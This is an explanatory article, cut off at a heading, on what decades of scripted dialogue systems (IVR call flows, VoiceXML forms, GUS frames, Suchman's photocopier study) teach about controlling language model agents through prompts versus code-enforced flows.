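# What decades of scripted dialogue systems teach about controlling language model agents

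## What scripted dialogue systems and language model agents are

A dialogue system is a program that holds a conversation with a person, in speech or in writing, usually to get a task done such as checking a balance or booking a flight. For most of their history these programs followed scripts, in which engineers specified the questions the program would ask, the answers it would accept and what it would do after each answer. Since about 2023 developers have built many dialogue systems around large language models, which learn from huge quantities of text and can produce a plausible reply to almost anything a person says. Developers who use these models write far less themselves but have less control over what the program does next, and many have since reintroduced some form of script around the model.

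### From keypad menus to speech

The scripted dialogue system most people have used is interactive voice response (IVR), the automated voice that answers a company's telephone. In older IVR systems, callers reply by pressing keys. Each key on a touch-tone telephone, which the Bell System introduced in 1963, sends a pair of tones that a machine can easily identify. In January 1964 IBM announced the 7770, which took digits from the telephone line, passed them to a mainframe and played back an answer assembled from a vocabulary of up to 128 words stored on a magnetic drum. A Detroit bank installed one so that tellers could look up customers' accounts, and schools in Michigan used one to report absent pupils.

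Speech recognition let callers speak instead of pressing keys, but at first it changed little else. In 1992 AT&T introduced a system that worked like a five-option keypad menu, except that callers chose the type of call by saying "collect", "calling card", "operator" or one of two other phrases. According to Pieraccini and Lubensky (2005), in *Spoken Language Communication with Machines*, the system took over more than a billion calls a year from human operators and reportedly saved AT&T more than $600 million annually.

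Longer conversations need more components. A caller booking a flight, for example, must supply an origin, destination, airline and date. Engineers call each of these a slot, and the set of slots for one task a form or frame. The caller says, "I want to fly from Boston to Denver on Tuesday." A speech recogniser turns the sound into words, usually with a score for how reliable the transcription is. A language understanding component turns the words into data: the intent is to book a flight, the origin is Boston, the destination is Denver and the date is Tuesday. The dialogue manager, which keeps track of the conversation and chooses the system's next action, records these values and chooses to ask for the missing airline. A generator produces the question, in older systems from a prewritten template, and the system plays it as synthesised or recorded speech. *Challenges for Spoken Dialogue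 Systems*, Glass's 1999 survey from MIT, describes much the same sequence and lists the minimum components as a recogniser, a dialogue manager and some means of conveying an answer.

### The dialogue manager's two jobs

*Frame-Based Dialogue Systems* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), a chapter of the standard textbook on language processing, divides the dialogue manager's two jobs between two components. A state tracker records everything the caller has asked for so far, including in the latest sentence. If the caller says "make it Wednesday", the tracker changes the date and leaves the other three slots unchanged. A policy then determines the next action from the state of the conversation. Early commercial systems had a short policy of asking questions until every slot was full, querying the database and reporting the result. A more elaborate policy also determines when to confirm a value, ask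 for clarification or say that the system did not understand.

The policy also determines who controls the conversation. In directed dialogue, the system asks narrow questions and expects only the answers it has prepared for. In mixed-initiative dialogue, the caller can also change the course of the conversation, for example by answering three questions at once or going back to an earlier one. Glass observed that directed questions such as "What is the departure city?" get shorter replies and so succeed more often, while mixed initiative produces more errors and can confuse new users.

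A real call from Communicator, a US research project, has all of these parts. *2000 Communicator Dialogue Act Tagged* (Prasad and Walker, 2004) includes the transcript and is distributed by the Linguistic Data Consortium, an archive of language recordings. The caller asked for a business trip to Atlanta from BWI, the airport at Baltimore. The recogniser got most of the request right but transcribed "airport in baltimore" at the end as "to portland". At some later point the system dropped Atlanta and kept Portland as the destination. It asked for an airline, a day and a time, got all three right, and then asked the caller to confirm a trip from Baltimore to Portland on Southwest on July 17, at around nine in the morning. For reasons that are unclear, the caller said, "That is correct yes." The system could not use this answer and asked for a plain yes or no, so the caller said yes. The caller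 then chose a date and time for the flight home from Portland, and the system offered a $652 trip to the wrong city.

### A short chronology

- 1964 onwards: touch-tone IVR. It spread through call centres in the following decades as storing recorded speech became cheaper.
- 1977: Bobrow and colleagues published GUS, a travel-planning program built on frames. Jurafsky and Martin credit it with founding the frame-based approach.
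- Mid-1990s: two start-ups, Nuance and SpeechWorks, sold directed speech systems to airlines, parcel carriers and brokers. Pieraccini and Lubensky describe the new profession that came with them, the voice user interface (VUI) designer, who wrote the exact prompts and the call flow. A flow is a hand-written set of steps and permitted transitions that a conversation must follow, and a call flow is the telephone version. The trade came to expect VUI-completeness, meaning that the designer specified the system's behaviour in advance for every situation that could arise.
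- 2000: an industry group published VoiceXML 1.0, a markup language for writing telephone dialogues much as one writes web pages, with forms for the caller to fill. Version 2.0 followed in 2004.
- 2000 and 2001: the large data collections of Communicator, which DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency, paid for. The original aim, according to the Linguistic Data Consortium's *2000 Communicator Evaluation*, was that a user could plan a three-leg trip with hotels and rental cars in a single ten-minute session. Walker, Aberdeen and colleagues, in *DARPA communicator dialog travel planning systems*, compared nine systems from the June 2000 round, all with some form of mixed initiative.
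- From about 2000: researchers, first at AT&T and Bell Laboratories, began to learn policies from data instead of writing them by hand.
- From about 2010: phone assistants such as Apple's Siri, and then platforms on which a developer lists the intents a user may have and the slots each one needs. Amazon's kit for adding skills to its Alexa assistant works roughly this way.
- From 2023: language model agents.

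Jurafsky and Martin say that the frame was the dominant industrial design for over thirty years after GUS, but also that it "finally" came into wide commercial use around 2010, two claims that are hard to reconcile. Pieraccini and Lubensky, who worked at IBM and knew the telephone business firsthand, write that the industry used call flows in the 1990s, while freer conversation stayed in research labs. In 2005, only about 5% of IVR lines in the United States could handle speech, so for most callers a dialogue system was still a keypad menu.

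### Language model agents

A language model agent is a large language model that works through a task over many steps by calling tools and talking to a user. OpenAI's *A practical guide to building agents* lists three components: the model, the tools (functions the model may call, such as a flight search or a booking) and the instructions. The instructions are usually in a system prompt, a standing text that the model receives along with the conversation. A small program that developers call the harness runs around these components. *Inference after coding agents* (2026) repeats a common short definition, that an agent "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal".

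*Towards the Harness of Embodied Agents* (2026) describes this simple loop for robots, and agents that write software use the same one. In each round, the harness gathers the text the model needs, the model reads it and names one tool call, and the harness executes the call and appends the result to the text. The task ends when the model replies without a tool call. In the research prototype that *Understanding the Architecture of Coding Agents* (2026) examines, the entire loop takes 18 lines of code, including a cap on rounds.

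In the flight booking, the model might have a page of written instructions to find out the origin, destination, airline and date, search for flights, read the choice back, and book only after the caller says yes. The caller gives two cities and a day. The model writes a question about the airline, and because the reply contains no tool call, the loop stops until the caller answers. The caller says, "Any of them, as long as I'm there before noon." The model requests a search that includes an arrival time, reads the results and offers two flights. No engineer wrote a step for the caller's answer. In a directed system it would probably have been a no-match, which occurs when the system has no prepared interpretation for what the user said.

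In a language model agent, the model does both of the dialogue manager's jobs. It tracks the session by rereading the transcript and chooses the next action by writing it. Maas (2025), in the Stanford lecture *Dialog Systems Overview*, says that something must still act as the dialogue manager and keep structured data about the task, beyond the conversation history. Many agents have no such record outside the transcript. *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* (2026) describes frameworks that store progress as sentences such as "step 3 completed" and rely on the model to act on them.

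### Two places to put control

A developer may want the agent never to book before the caller has confirmed. If the developer puts that rule in the agent's instructions, the agent is prompt-controlled, meaning that its procedure is written in its instructions and the model decides each step. The developer can instead put the rule in code. The agent is then flow-controlled, meaning that the program decides or limits the next step and the model does the rest. The smallest form of flow control is an action gate, which is code that withholds an action from the model until a stated condition holds. In this example, the harness would block the booking call until all four slots had values and the log contained a yes from the caller.

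Definitions of "agent" vary. Anthropic's *Building effective agents*, from December 2024, reserves the term for systems in which the model directs its own process, and calls those with predefined code paths workflows. OpenAI's guide is stricter and excludes any application in which the model does not control the workflow. In practice the two kinds overlap. Anthropic's *Common workflow patterns for AI agents* describes workflows that fix the overall path and the checkpoints but leave the model free within each step, and Maas shows students a commercial tool in which every state of a hand-drawn flow has its own language model prompt.

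*LLM-as-Code* (2026) argues for putting rules in code because a model samples its decisions, so it follows a rule in the prompt only with some probability. A capable model will follow a three-step recipe most of the time, but as rules accumulate they compete for its attention, and past some point adding another makes its behaviour harder to predict.

*How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* measured how much this matters by varying only how strongly the record of progress influenced the agent, with the model, task rules and test episodes held fixed. With only the raw transcript, the open model Qwen3-235B succeeded in 38% of episodes under strict scoring. An exact checklist raised that to 55%, explicit directives to 84%, and enforcing the rules in code to 98%. The model did not reason step by step at each turn in these tests. Turning that reasoning on fixed the failures of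 text-only tracking for a frontier model but not for the open ones, so the size of the gap depends a good deal on the model.

### Measuring controllability and flexibility

Comparisons of these designs often discuss control and flexibility but rarely define them. Control is the share of conversations in which the system does everything its designers' rules require and nothing they forbid, whatever the user says. To measure it, a tester needs the written rules, a log of the system's actions and a set of test conversations that includes uncooperative callers. Flexibility is the share of conversations in which users reach their goal even though they depart from the order the designer expected, for example by filling all four slots at once, changing a date or asking about baggage halfway through. To measure it, the tester can run each task twice, once with a caller who answers only what the system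 asks and once with a caller who departs from the expected order, and compare the success rates.

The Atlanta call shows why neither number is enough alone. The system asked its questions, read the answers back and went on only after a yes. The transcript gives no sign that it broke a rule, but it still failed the task. Jurafsky and Martin define the slot error rate as the number of missing, extra or wrong slots divided by the number there should have been. For this call, which had slots for origin, destination, airline and date, that rate is one in four and the task success rate is zero.

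The definitions allow a system to have both qualities, as a good human travel agent would. Glass described a trade-off between them in 1999. Systems recognised words more accurately when they accepted only certain words at each point, and lost some of that accuracy when callers could ask anything at any time. Language models handle free wording far better than the old components did, so much of the reason for that trade-off is gone. The drawbacks of freedom are now more often skipped rules and wasted steps. *Complete Cyclic Subtask Graphs for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) tested a design in which an agent may move from any subtask to any other. This freedom helped most where the agent had to explore or recover from mistakes, and it could add overhead where the steps had a stable order. The steps of a flight booking have a stable order unless the caller changes their mind.

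This history raises three questions for anyone building language model agents now. What did decades of scripted systems teach about the trade-off between control and flexibility, and which of those lessons reflect the limits of old speech recognisers rather than limits that would hold for any machine? Did the industry abandon hand-written flows, as people often claim, and if so, why? In spring 2025, Maas still taught students that frame-based systems were the industrial state of the art, because systems built on language models were not yet reliable or controllable enough. Which of the old faults, such as rejecting "that is correct yes" or confirming the trip to Portland, return when a developer puts a flow around a language model?

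## Call flows: writing every step in advance

A call flow is a graph. Each node holds a prompt that the system plays to the caller, and each arrow out of the node carries a condition on what the caller does next. A minimal flow for the flight booking starts by playing "Which city are you leaving from?" When the recogniser returns a city, the system follows an arrow to a node that plays "Where are you flying to?" Two more nodes ask for the airline and the date, and a last one reads the flight back. *Where Do We Go from Here?* (Pieraccini and Huerta, 2008) traces the call flow to keypad menus, which have the same structure with digits on the arrows.

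Flows in real use needed more nodes than this, because callers stay silent, mumble or say something unexpected. If a designer drew every retry, a single question became a first prompt, a reworded prompt, a prompt for silence and a confirmation. Vendors packaged these steps into reusable units, which SpeechWorks sold as Dialogue Modules and Nuance as Dialogue Objects. A unit could collect a date or a credit card number and handle the retries, so the designer could again draw one node per question.

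### Directed dialogue

A call flow works only if callers say things its designer planned for. Directed dialogue made that likely. It relied on the assumption, stated by Pieraccini and Huerta, that a well-designed prompt largely controls what people say in reply. Callers may say nearly anything to an airline's information line that opens with "How can I help you today?", but most will answer "Are you interested in arrivals or departures?" with one of two words. Designers therefore wrote each prompt together with its grammar, the set of phrases the recogniser would accept at that moment. Most research prototypes instead tried to understand as much as they could at every point in the call.

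Narrow prompts had advantages besides the more accurate recognition that Glass described. Callers hesitate and restart less when asked a specific question, as Oviatt reported in 1995, and that makes their speech easier to recognise. Many callers do not know what to say to an open question because it gives them no idea of what the system can do.

The biggest difference between directed and open systems may have been in how they recovered from mistakes. When the recogniser's score was poor, a directed system could fall back on a narrower question, such as "I think you said Austin, is that correct?" The grammar for that question held little more than yes, no, a few synonyms and commands such as "operator". Open systems had no equally dependable way to recover, because the scores were too unreliable to show which part of a long sentence the recogniser had got wrong. The drawback of the directed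 approach was the kind of rigidity that made the Communicator system reject "That is correct yes".

Pieraccini and Huerta say that directed dialogue could reach much higher task completion than free conversation. They cite other people's studies and give no figures of their own, and one of them worked for a company that sold such systems. But Glass, who worked in a research laboratory, had reached much the same view of directed questions, so the claim is probably sound for the speech recognisers of that period.

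Directed dialogue worked only where callers already knew how the task was organised. Anyone who orders a pizza knows that it comes in sizes and has toppings, and most people who fly know that flights have numbers and can be late. But most callers to a computer help desk cannot say whether their problem is related to hardware, software, or networking, and a menu of every possible problem would take too long to read out. Designers instead asked one open question and passed the reply to a statistical classifier, which assigned it to one of a fixed number of categories. The technique took its name, How May I Help You, from a system that Gorin and colleagues described in 1997. After the open question, the call continued as directed dialogue, because each category matched a branch the designer had already written into the call flow.

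### VUI-completeness

Commercial designers already worked by the rule that the specification must cover every situation in advance, and Pieraccini and Huerta named it VUI-completeness. Under this rule, either the caller completes the task as the specification describes, or the system starts a fallback, such as a transfer to an operator.

The specification was a large document containing a graph of every state in the dialogue, with arrows between them. Tables gave the exact wording of each state's prompt, the kinds of reply the system accepted, and the conditions for following each arrow, which could depend on earlier answers, on what the company's database returned or on who the caller was. The client approved this document, and a separate team of developers then built what it described. According to Pieraccini and Huerta, most commercial dialogue managers also used nodes and arrows because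 developers could then copy the graph almost directly into the software.

In early systems, programmers wrote each application from scratch as nested "if" statements, which became impossible to maintain beyond a certain size. Later products provided a reusable engine for moving around a graph, so developers supplied only the graph. The engine could check the graph for unreachable nodes and loops before anyone made a call.

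Research systems rarely met the standard. Many of them chose the next action by reasoning from goals and subgoals, which made it hard to predict everything they might do. Pieraccini and Huerta suggest that if the Communicator project had begun from a complete specification, part of its evaluation would have been checking each system against it. Instead, its nine teams built nine different travel agents from a common set of requirements.

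### Counting the arrows

The plain flow breaks down when a caller answers several questions at once. For example, a caller asked for a date might say, "Tuesday, from Boston, on United." Pieraccini and Huerta call this over-specification and point out that a plain flow would have to show every possible subset of answers. They don't count the subsets, but n questions have 2^n of them.

If a task has *n* slots and the caller may fill any of them in any reply, the flow needs one state for each set of slots that might already be full, or 2^*n* states. In any transition, each slot was already full, is filled by the reply, or stays empty, which gives 3^*n* combinations. The reply fills nothing in 2^*n* of these, which leaves 3^*n* − 2^*n* forward transitions, where the reply fills at least one slot.

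| Slots | Transitions if the system asks in a fixed order | States if the caller may fill any subset | Forward transitions if the caller may fill any subset |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 4 | 5 |
| 4 | 4 | 16 | 65 |
| 6 | 6 | 64 | 665 |
| 10 | 10 | 1,024 | 58,025 |

The flight booking has four slots and needs 65 arrows. A task with ten slots, such as a trip with a hotel and a car, needs 58,025 arrows.

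These figures leave out corrections. If the caller may also change a slot that is already full, every state needs a transition for every set of slots the caller could mention, which comes to 240 transitions for four slots and a little over a million for ten. The figures also count only which slots are full, not their values. A strictly plain flow has no memory apart from the current node, so it would need a separate node for each trip it might read back. With 50 cities, there are 2,450 pairs of origin and destination. Telephone platforms avoided this by keeping the values in variables, which is already a step away from the plain flow.

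Splitting ten slots into two groups of five reduces the number of transitions from 58,025 to 422, or 211 per group. But a caller who is still in the first group cannot mention anything that belongs to the second. Directed dialogue puts each slot in its own group, so it needs only one transition per slot. Designers would therefore have had a reason to ask narrow questions even with better speech recognisers.

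### Digressions

A caller may also leave the task briefly, which designers call a digression. For example, halfway through the booking they may ask how many bags they can take, and expect to carry on afterwards.

If a flow has *k* steps and *m* side topics, and a caller may raise any topic at any step, the designer has to draw *k* × *m* arrows out of the main path. A flow with 12 steps and 8 side topics needs 96. Returning is harder because a plain flow records the caller's place only by the current node, so a single node about baggage cannot lead back to the right one of 12 steps. The designer can draw a separate copy of each side topic for each step, 96 in all, each with its own arrow back. Otherwise, every caller who asks about baggage has to return to the same place, such as the main menu, and start again. With the copies, the flow has 192 extra arrows, and a ninth topic adds 24 more.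 If callers may raise a second side topic while they are still on the first, the designer needs another 672 copies.

Programmers had solved this problem long before with the subroutine. The program stores its current position, runs the subroutine and returns to that position. In 2001 Pieraccini and colleagues added two kinds of arrow to a dialogue manager named ETUDE. A GOSUB arrow, available at any node, took the caller to a side topic and brought them back, while a GOTO arrow took them to a new topic for good. Some engines also let a designer declare an arrow once for a whole set of nodes. With both features, the eight side topics need eight declarations and one rule for returning, and a ninth topic needs one more declaration. Digressions within digressions need no extra drawing, because the engine keeps a list of stored positions.

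A return mechanism removes the arrows, but the designer or the engine still has two decisions to make. At every step, one of them must decide whether the caller is answering the question or starting a digression. When the caller comes back, one of them must also decide whether the step they left is out of date. Suppose the system is reading back a Tuesday flight when the caller asks about Wednesday fares and decides to switch. A simple return would resume reading the Tuesday flight. The designer has to work out which answers each side topic can change and which steps the system must then repeat.

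### The functional model, and a misconception

Subroutines and jumps are part of what Pieraccini and Huerta call the functional model. This model still consists of nodes and arrows, but a node can run any code, an arrow can test any condition, and all nodes can read and write shared memory. A whole dialogue can serve as a single node in a larger one.

In this form, the four-slot flight needs only four rules. If the origin is empty, the first rule asks for it, and the others do the same for the destination, the airline and the date. After every reply, the engine starts again at the top and asks the first question whose slot is empty. If the caller opens with "Denver, on United", the destination and airline are filled, so the engine asks for the origin and then the date. These four rules replace 65 arrows, and ten slots need ten rules. A flight system from MIT worked in roughly this way, and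 so does the algorithm that the VoiceXML standard prescribes for filling in forms.

The 16 states still exist as combinations of values in the shared memory, but nobody has to draw them. A tester who wants to check every path through the booking still has 65 moves to try. This matters for VUI-completeness because a client who signs off four rules has to work out what they imply, instead of tracing each path on a plain flow.

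The functional model of a call flow is a computer program in graphical form, so it can conduct any conversation that a program can conduct. Each node amounts to a function call and each arrow to a conditional statement. The plain call flow is a finite-state machine, which has a fixed number of states and whose current state determines everything it will do next. The functional model looks like one, but its next action also depends on the contents of memory, which may include lists of any length. Pieraccini and Huerta wrote partly to correct the common belief that all flows are finite-state machines and therefore too weak for mixed-initiative conversation.

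The belief is partly true, though the true part has more to do with labour than with computing power. A person has to foresee the situations and write down what happens in them. Pieraccini and Huerta accept that this becomes impractical for tasks that call for planning, such as diagnosing a fault together with the caller. Wei and Rudnicky's Communicator system built its list of things to ask during the call, because it could not know in advance how many flights a trip would have. Pieraccini and Huerta doubt, however, that systems like this one could be VUI-complete.

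### What a complete specification leaves out

A specification can cover only the situations its author thought of, and the system can tell two situations apart only if its input differs between them. A designer can make any flow formally complete by adding an "anything else" arrow to every node. That arrow catches input that fits none of the others, but it doesn't help when the input fits the wrong one, as when the Communicator system confirmed a trip to Portland for a caller who wanted Atlanta.

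The best study of this problem is older than the term VUI-completeness. Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist at Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto, filmed people using a large photocopier for the first time with a scripted on-screen guide. She reported the results in her doctoral thesis, *Plans and Situated Actions* (Suchman, 1985), which became a book in 1987. Duguid (2013), in *On rereading*, calls the book a landmark among challenges to the assumptions of artificial intelligence and cognitive science. The project grew out of complaints that an earlier version of the machine, with written instructions, was too complicated. Its designers could not understand the complaints. Suchman watched people use that version in offices for about 20 hours and found that they were visibly confused, and that an observer became just as confused.

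The guide asked the user about the originals and the copies they wanted, then used the answers to choose a plan, which was a series of steps with an instruction for each. For two-sided copies of a bound document, for example, the user first had to make a loose master copy, page by page, on the glass. Once it had chosen a plan, the program assumed that the user was carrying it out. Its only other information came from sensors, which registered events such as a closing lid or paper in a tray. The program started at the last step and worked backwards, checking whether the machine's state met each step's requirements, until it found an unmet requirement. It then displayed the instruction for that step.

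This often worked well. One pair found that their original was larger than standard paper and started the job again with the reduction setting. Their document was still on the glass and the cover was still closed, so the program skipped three steps and told them to press Start. The program had no record of their first attempt, but its check of the machine's state happened to give the right result.

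Trouble arose when the machine's state fit more than one account of what the user was doing. An instruction told users to slide a small document cover over the original. Several pairs thought this meant the whole lid assembly that held the cover, and closed that instead. The sensors registered a closed lid, which meant an earlier requirement was no longer met, so the program returned to the instruction for opening the lid. Users took this for the next step and concluded that they had done the last one properly. One user remarked that she had not slid anything firmly to the left and had "just banged it down", and her partner accepted this and went on. The pairs repeatedly cycled between the two screens. One pair decided that they had done everything and waited for the machine to copy by itself.

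Another user wanted four copies of a document with several pages. The feeder could take the whole stack, but she put in only the first page, as people had to do on older copiers. The sensor registered paper in the feeder, the program moved on, and the machine made four copies of page one. "So it made four of the first?" she asked aloud, looking at the screen, which showed that the copies were done. She put in page two. The program was still finishing the previous job and treated the new sheet as an original she had yet to remove, so the screen displayed an instruction to remove it. She thought this meant page one, which she had already replaced, so she waited for the machine to copy page two while the program waited for her to take it out.

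Users also saw faults that did not exist. One pair had asked for five copies of a bound document, and the machine produced only the master copy it needed to make the rest. The screen showed the next instruction for the master copy. "What do we do then?" one of them asked, and neither found an answer on the screen.

The guide technically met the standard of VUI-completeness in all of these cases, because the designers had specified a display for every state the sensors could register and the program showed the right one each time. The designers had assumed that a person who follows the instructions is carrying out the plan behind them. But users who had never seen the plan had to work out what each instruction referred to, and when they got it wrong, the sensors often gave the same readings as when they got it right. A person standing next to the copier would have understood the question about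 "four of the first" at once. Suchman encouraged people to work in pairs because they then explained their reasoning to each other, and so to the camera, but the program received none of that talk. Suchman later agreed, in an account on the site Women of IxD, that plans are useful, but said that a plan "doesn't literally get you from here to there".

Suchman chose first-time users because their difficulties expose work that experienced users no longer notice. The tapes are therefore good evidence of how such failures happen, but not of how common they are. The copier also could not process language, so some of its faults came from the limits of 1980s technology. A language model given the users' conversation as text could probably have explained the feeder in one sentence.

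### The same growth in present agent builders

Developers who build flow-controlled agents today often draw the flow as boxes and arrows. A language model words the replies, and in some products it also chooses which arrow to follow. VideoSDK's documentation page *How It Works* describes a product in which the graph engine runs the flow deterministically, and the model only writes the responses and extracts data from what the caller says. Such a flow is complete in a narrower sense than Pieraccini and Huerta described. A client can approve the graph in advance but not the sentences, because the model composes them during the call. The photocopier's limitation can also return. The model has access to everything the caller says, but the engine chooses the next node from the extracted values. If a caller reveals a misunderstanding that corresponds to no field, the model may address it in its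 reply while the flow continues as before.

Digressions still require as many hand-drawn arrows as they did in 2001. To let callers ask about baggage at any point in a 12-node flow, a developer who draws every arrow has to add 12 arrows out and 12 back. Current builders avoid this with a version of the declared arrow. Retell AI's *Global node* describes a node that the conversation can reach from anywhere without a drawn connection, and that can return the caller to where they left off. Future AGI's *Global Nodes* describes a similar feature in a tool that simulates test conversations, where control returns to the main flow if the global node has no outgoing arrow.

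Retell AI advises developers to use global nodes sparingly, because each one adds an option that the model has to distinguish from the others at every point in the conversation. If a node has three arrows of its own and the flow has eight global nodes, the model may have to consider eleven possible moves after one sentence from the caller. The drawing no longer grows with every topic, but each topic still adds a way to misread the caller, much as a telephone recogniser made more mistakes when its designer allowed more phrases at once. To help the model choose, the developer can write sample conversations that should or should not trigger the jump. Designers used to do similar work when they wrote grammars, although a model generalises from a few examples and a grammar accepted only what was in it.

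Loops have also come back. A caller's wording may keep matching the condition of a global node, so the conversation leaves the main path, returns and leaves again. Retell AI offers a setting that keeps the node from firing again for a number of steps, three by default. The setting stops the loop but doesn't reveal why the caller keeps saying the same thing, and a caller with a real second question about bags may have to wait a few steps to ask it.

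A developer can also keep the graph small by letting a language model handle several steps inside one node. Kore.ai's *Agent flows* recommends such a node where callers phrase things in many ways, because it can take on more complexity "without proportional node growth". Vonage's *Agentic NLU AI engine* describes a node that can take a date, a destination and a time from one sentence and follow the caller to a new topic. Both vendors are describing their own products, and neither gives test results. If these nodes work as described, a single one would replace the 65 arrows of the flight booking. But the agent is prompt-controlled inside that node, so the developer again relies on the model to ask for every slot and to come back after a digression.

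Pipecat Flows, a modern open-source framework from Daily, closely resembles the functional model. Daily's *Beyond the Context Window* describes a visual editor for paths that the developer draws in advance, and a programming interface for building the flow in code during the conversation. The code can change the model's instructions and available tools at each point. A developer can therefore let callers change topics freely while withholding the payment tool from the model until the caller has proved their identity.

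## Form filling: collecting information in any order

A form lists only the information the system has to collect, whereas a call flow lists the possible moves in a conversation. The same fixed procedure for every form determines what to ask next. The four rules for the flight booking in the previous section amount to a form, and the idea behind them dates from 1977.

### GUS and its frames

Daniel Bobrow and five colleagues built GUS, short for Genial Understander System, at Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto. GUS played a travel agent for a client who wanted a simple return trip to one city in California. On the first page of their paper, reproduced in Maas (2022), *Dialog system design*, they wrote that they had designed GUS for "a sympathetic and highly cooperative human" and that anyone could plan a trip more easily by other means. They limited GUS to one subject partly because a client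 who wants a flight has a narrow range of purposes, so the program has fewer meanings to consider.

Each slot in a frame has a type, which limits the values it can take, and a question the system uses to ask for that value. *Chatbots & Dialogue Systems*, an earlier chapter of Jurafsky and Martin's textbook, gives a flight frame with six slots for the city, date and time of both departure and arrival. A type can itself be a frame. The date type in GUS had slots for the month, the year, the weekday and a day from 1 to 31. After each reply, the system fills every slot the reply mentions and then asks the question for an empty slot.

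The chapter reprints a conversation with GUS. The program asked where the client wanted to go, and he said, "I want to go to San Diego on May 28." That filled two slots, so GUS skipped the question about the date and asked what time he wanted to leave. He replied that he had to be in San Diego before 10 am. A plain call flow has no branch for this answer, because it gives an arrival time where the node expects a departure time. GUS offered a flight that landed at 9.15 and never repeated its question, since the choice of flight determined the departure time.

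The cooperative client gave his name as Dan Bobrow, so he was presumably one of GUS's builders. He never said which city he was leaving from, but GUS confirmed a flight from San Jose, probably because its designers had set that city as the default.

Designers could also attach rules to slots. For example, once the user has named a destination, a rule may enter the same city as the place to stay in a separate hotel frame. With several frames, the system has to work out which one a reply belongs to. "Tuesday" could be a flight date or a check-in date, so these systems use further rules based on the user's words and the system's last question.

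### The VoiceXML algorithm

Telephone companies turned the frame into a standard product. AT&T began work on a markup language for telephone dialogues in 1995, and by 1998 Lucent, Motorola and IBM had versions of their own. The four companies then agreed on a common language, VoiceXML. Platforms that follow W3C's *Voice Extensible Markup Language (VoiceXML) Version 2.0* (2004) all run the same procedure, the Form Interpretation Algorithm, so the author has to write only the form. A form for the flight booking could look like this:

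```xml
<form id="flight">
  <grammar src="whole_request.grxml"/>
  <initial name="opening">
    <prompt>Which flight would you like?</prompt>
  </initial>
  <field name="origin">
    <grammar src="city.grxml"/>
    <prompt>Which city are you leaving from?</prompt>
  </field>
  <field name="destination">
    <grammar src="city.grxml"/>
    <prompt>Where are you flying to?</prompt>
  </field>
  <field name="airline">
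    <grammar src="airline.grxml"/>
    <prompt>Which airline?</prompt>
  </field>
  <field name="date">
    <grammar src="date.grxml"/>
    <prompt>What day are you leaving?</prompt>
  </field>
  <block>
    <submit next="/search" namelist="origin destination airline date"/>
  </block>
</form>
```

Each field is a slot. The grammar at the top belongs to the whole form and can fill several fields from one sentence. A grammar inside a field fills only that field. The form needs these too, because "Boston" alone could be an origin or a destination. The block at the end sends the four values to the airline's server.

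When a call enters the form, the algorithm creates an empty variable for each item and sets a counter of prompts to one. It then repeats three phases:

1. Select. Every item has a guard condition, which by default tests whether its variable has a value. The algorithm picks the first item in the document that still lacks one.
2. Collect. It plays the item's prompt, switches on the item's grammar along with the form's, and waits for the caller to say something or for an event such as silence or a request for help.
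3. Process. It copies the values it has recognised into the matching variables, whichever question it had just asked, and runs any code the author attached to those fields. Then it selects again.

The caller in the previous section who opened with "Denver, on United" would take the algorithm through four passes.

| Pass | Item selected | Caller supplies | Still empty afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
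| 1 | opening question | destination, airline | origin, date |
| 2 | origin | origin | date |
| 3 | date | date | none |
| 4 | final block | nothing | none |

If the caller had answered the origin question with "From Boston, on Tuesday", the form's grammar would have filled both fields and the third pass would have gone straight to the block. The author does not plan for either case. Four fields replace the 65 transitions in the full graph, and adding a fifth slot takes one more field, while the graph would need another 146 transitions.

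Retries also need no extra code. If a reply matches no grammar, no variable changes, so the next pass selects the same field again. The prompt counter lets the author supply a different prompt for the second attempt, usually a shorter one. In one of W3C's examples, "What kind of credit card do you have?" becomes "Type of card?"

Form filling saves the author work on arrows, but some of that work moves into the grammar, which has to accept any mixture of the four values in any order. The grammar can do this by repeating a choice among four kinds of phrase, so it grows with the number of slots, not the number of subsets. But it stays active at every question, so the recogniser has more phrases to confuse. The author can avoid this by declaring a field modal, which switches off every grammar except the field's own, but then the caller can answer only the question asked.

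A form can also return a caller to the right question after an interruption without storing the caller's place. In one of W3C's samples, a mock telephone survey on American foreign policy, the caller may say "exit" at any question, and the form then asks whether the caller really wants to leave. If the caller says no, the code erases that reply and the algorithm selects the first survey question that still has no answer.

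### Where forms break

Guard conditions handle simple dependencies, such as making the return date field available only once the caller has asked for a round trip. This works as long as the author can list every slot that might be needed, which is impossible for a trip with an unknown number of legs. Pieraccini and Huerta describe how developers who found fixed VoiceXML pages too limiting began to write server programs that produced a new page during the call. Such a program can add three more fields when the caller mentions another city, but the client who has to approve the design can no longer read the whole form in one place.

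Slots can also depend on each other in ways the algorithm ignores. The textbook's flight frame has slots for departure time and arrival time. A loop that asks until every slot is full would ask for both, although one is usually enough to choose a flight.

When a caller changes an answer, the algorithm copies the new value into the variable without checking whether it already has one, so "make it Wednesday" replaces Tuesday if the grammar accepts the phrase. But this doesn't update anything the form inferred from the old value. In W3C's sample weather service, a rule fills in California when a caller names Los Angeles without a state because, according to a comment in the code, most customers are there. If the caller could then switch to Portland, the form would hold Portland, California. The sample avoids this by letting the caller say only yes or no to the final question, and a "no" erases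 both the city and the state. In the sample credit card form, a "no" likewise erases the card type, number and expiry date, so a caller with one wrong digit has to give all three again.

Forms do worse with two tasks at once. A page may contain one form for hotels and another for car rental, with the grammars of both active throughout. If the caller answers a hotel question with a remark about a car, the algorithm moves to the car form and carries the remark over, so the caller need not repeat it. But every form resets its variables when it starts, so when the caller returns to the hotel form, the earlier answers are gone unless the author saved them elsewhere. VoiceXML also has subdialogs, which work like the subroutines in the previous section and preserve the first form, but the author has to decide in advance which task can interrupt which.

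Some goals can't be expressed as a list of slots. A caller who wants the cheapest way to reach Denver this week has no date to give, because the date is part of what the system should find. Fault diagnosis is even harder to fit into a form, because the result of each test determines what is worth asking next.

Several start-ups tried to sell assistants without such limits between 2013 and 2017. In Maas's case study, GoButler, customers could ask for anything by text message, from a restaurant booking to the cancellation of a cable subscription, and a human operator carried out the request. The founders of these companies expected to gather enough data to automate most of this work, but the data did not cover all the possible tasks, and acting on a request often still took a person. According to Maas, only assistants for narrow, valuable services and tools for building them remained. Companies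 fail for many reasons, but the survivors dealt with tasks whose slots a designer can still write down.

### Tool calls as forms

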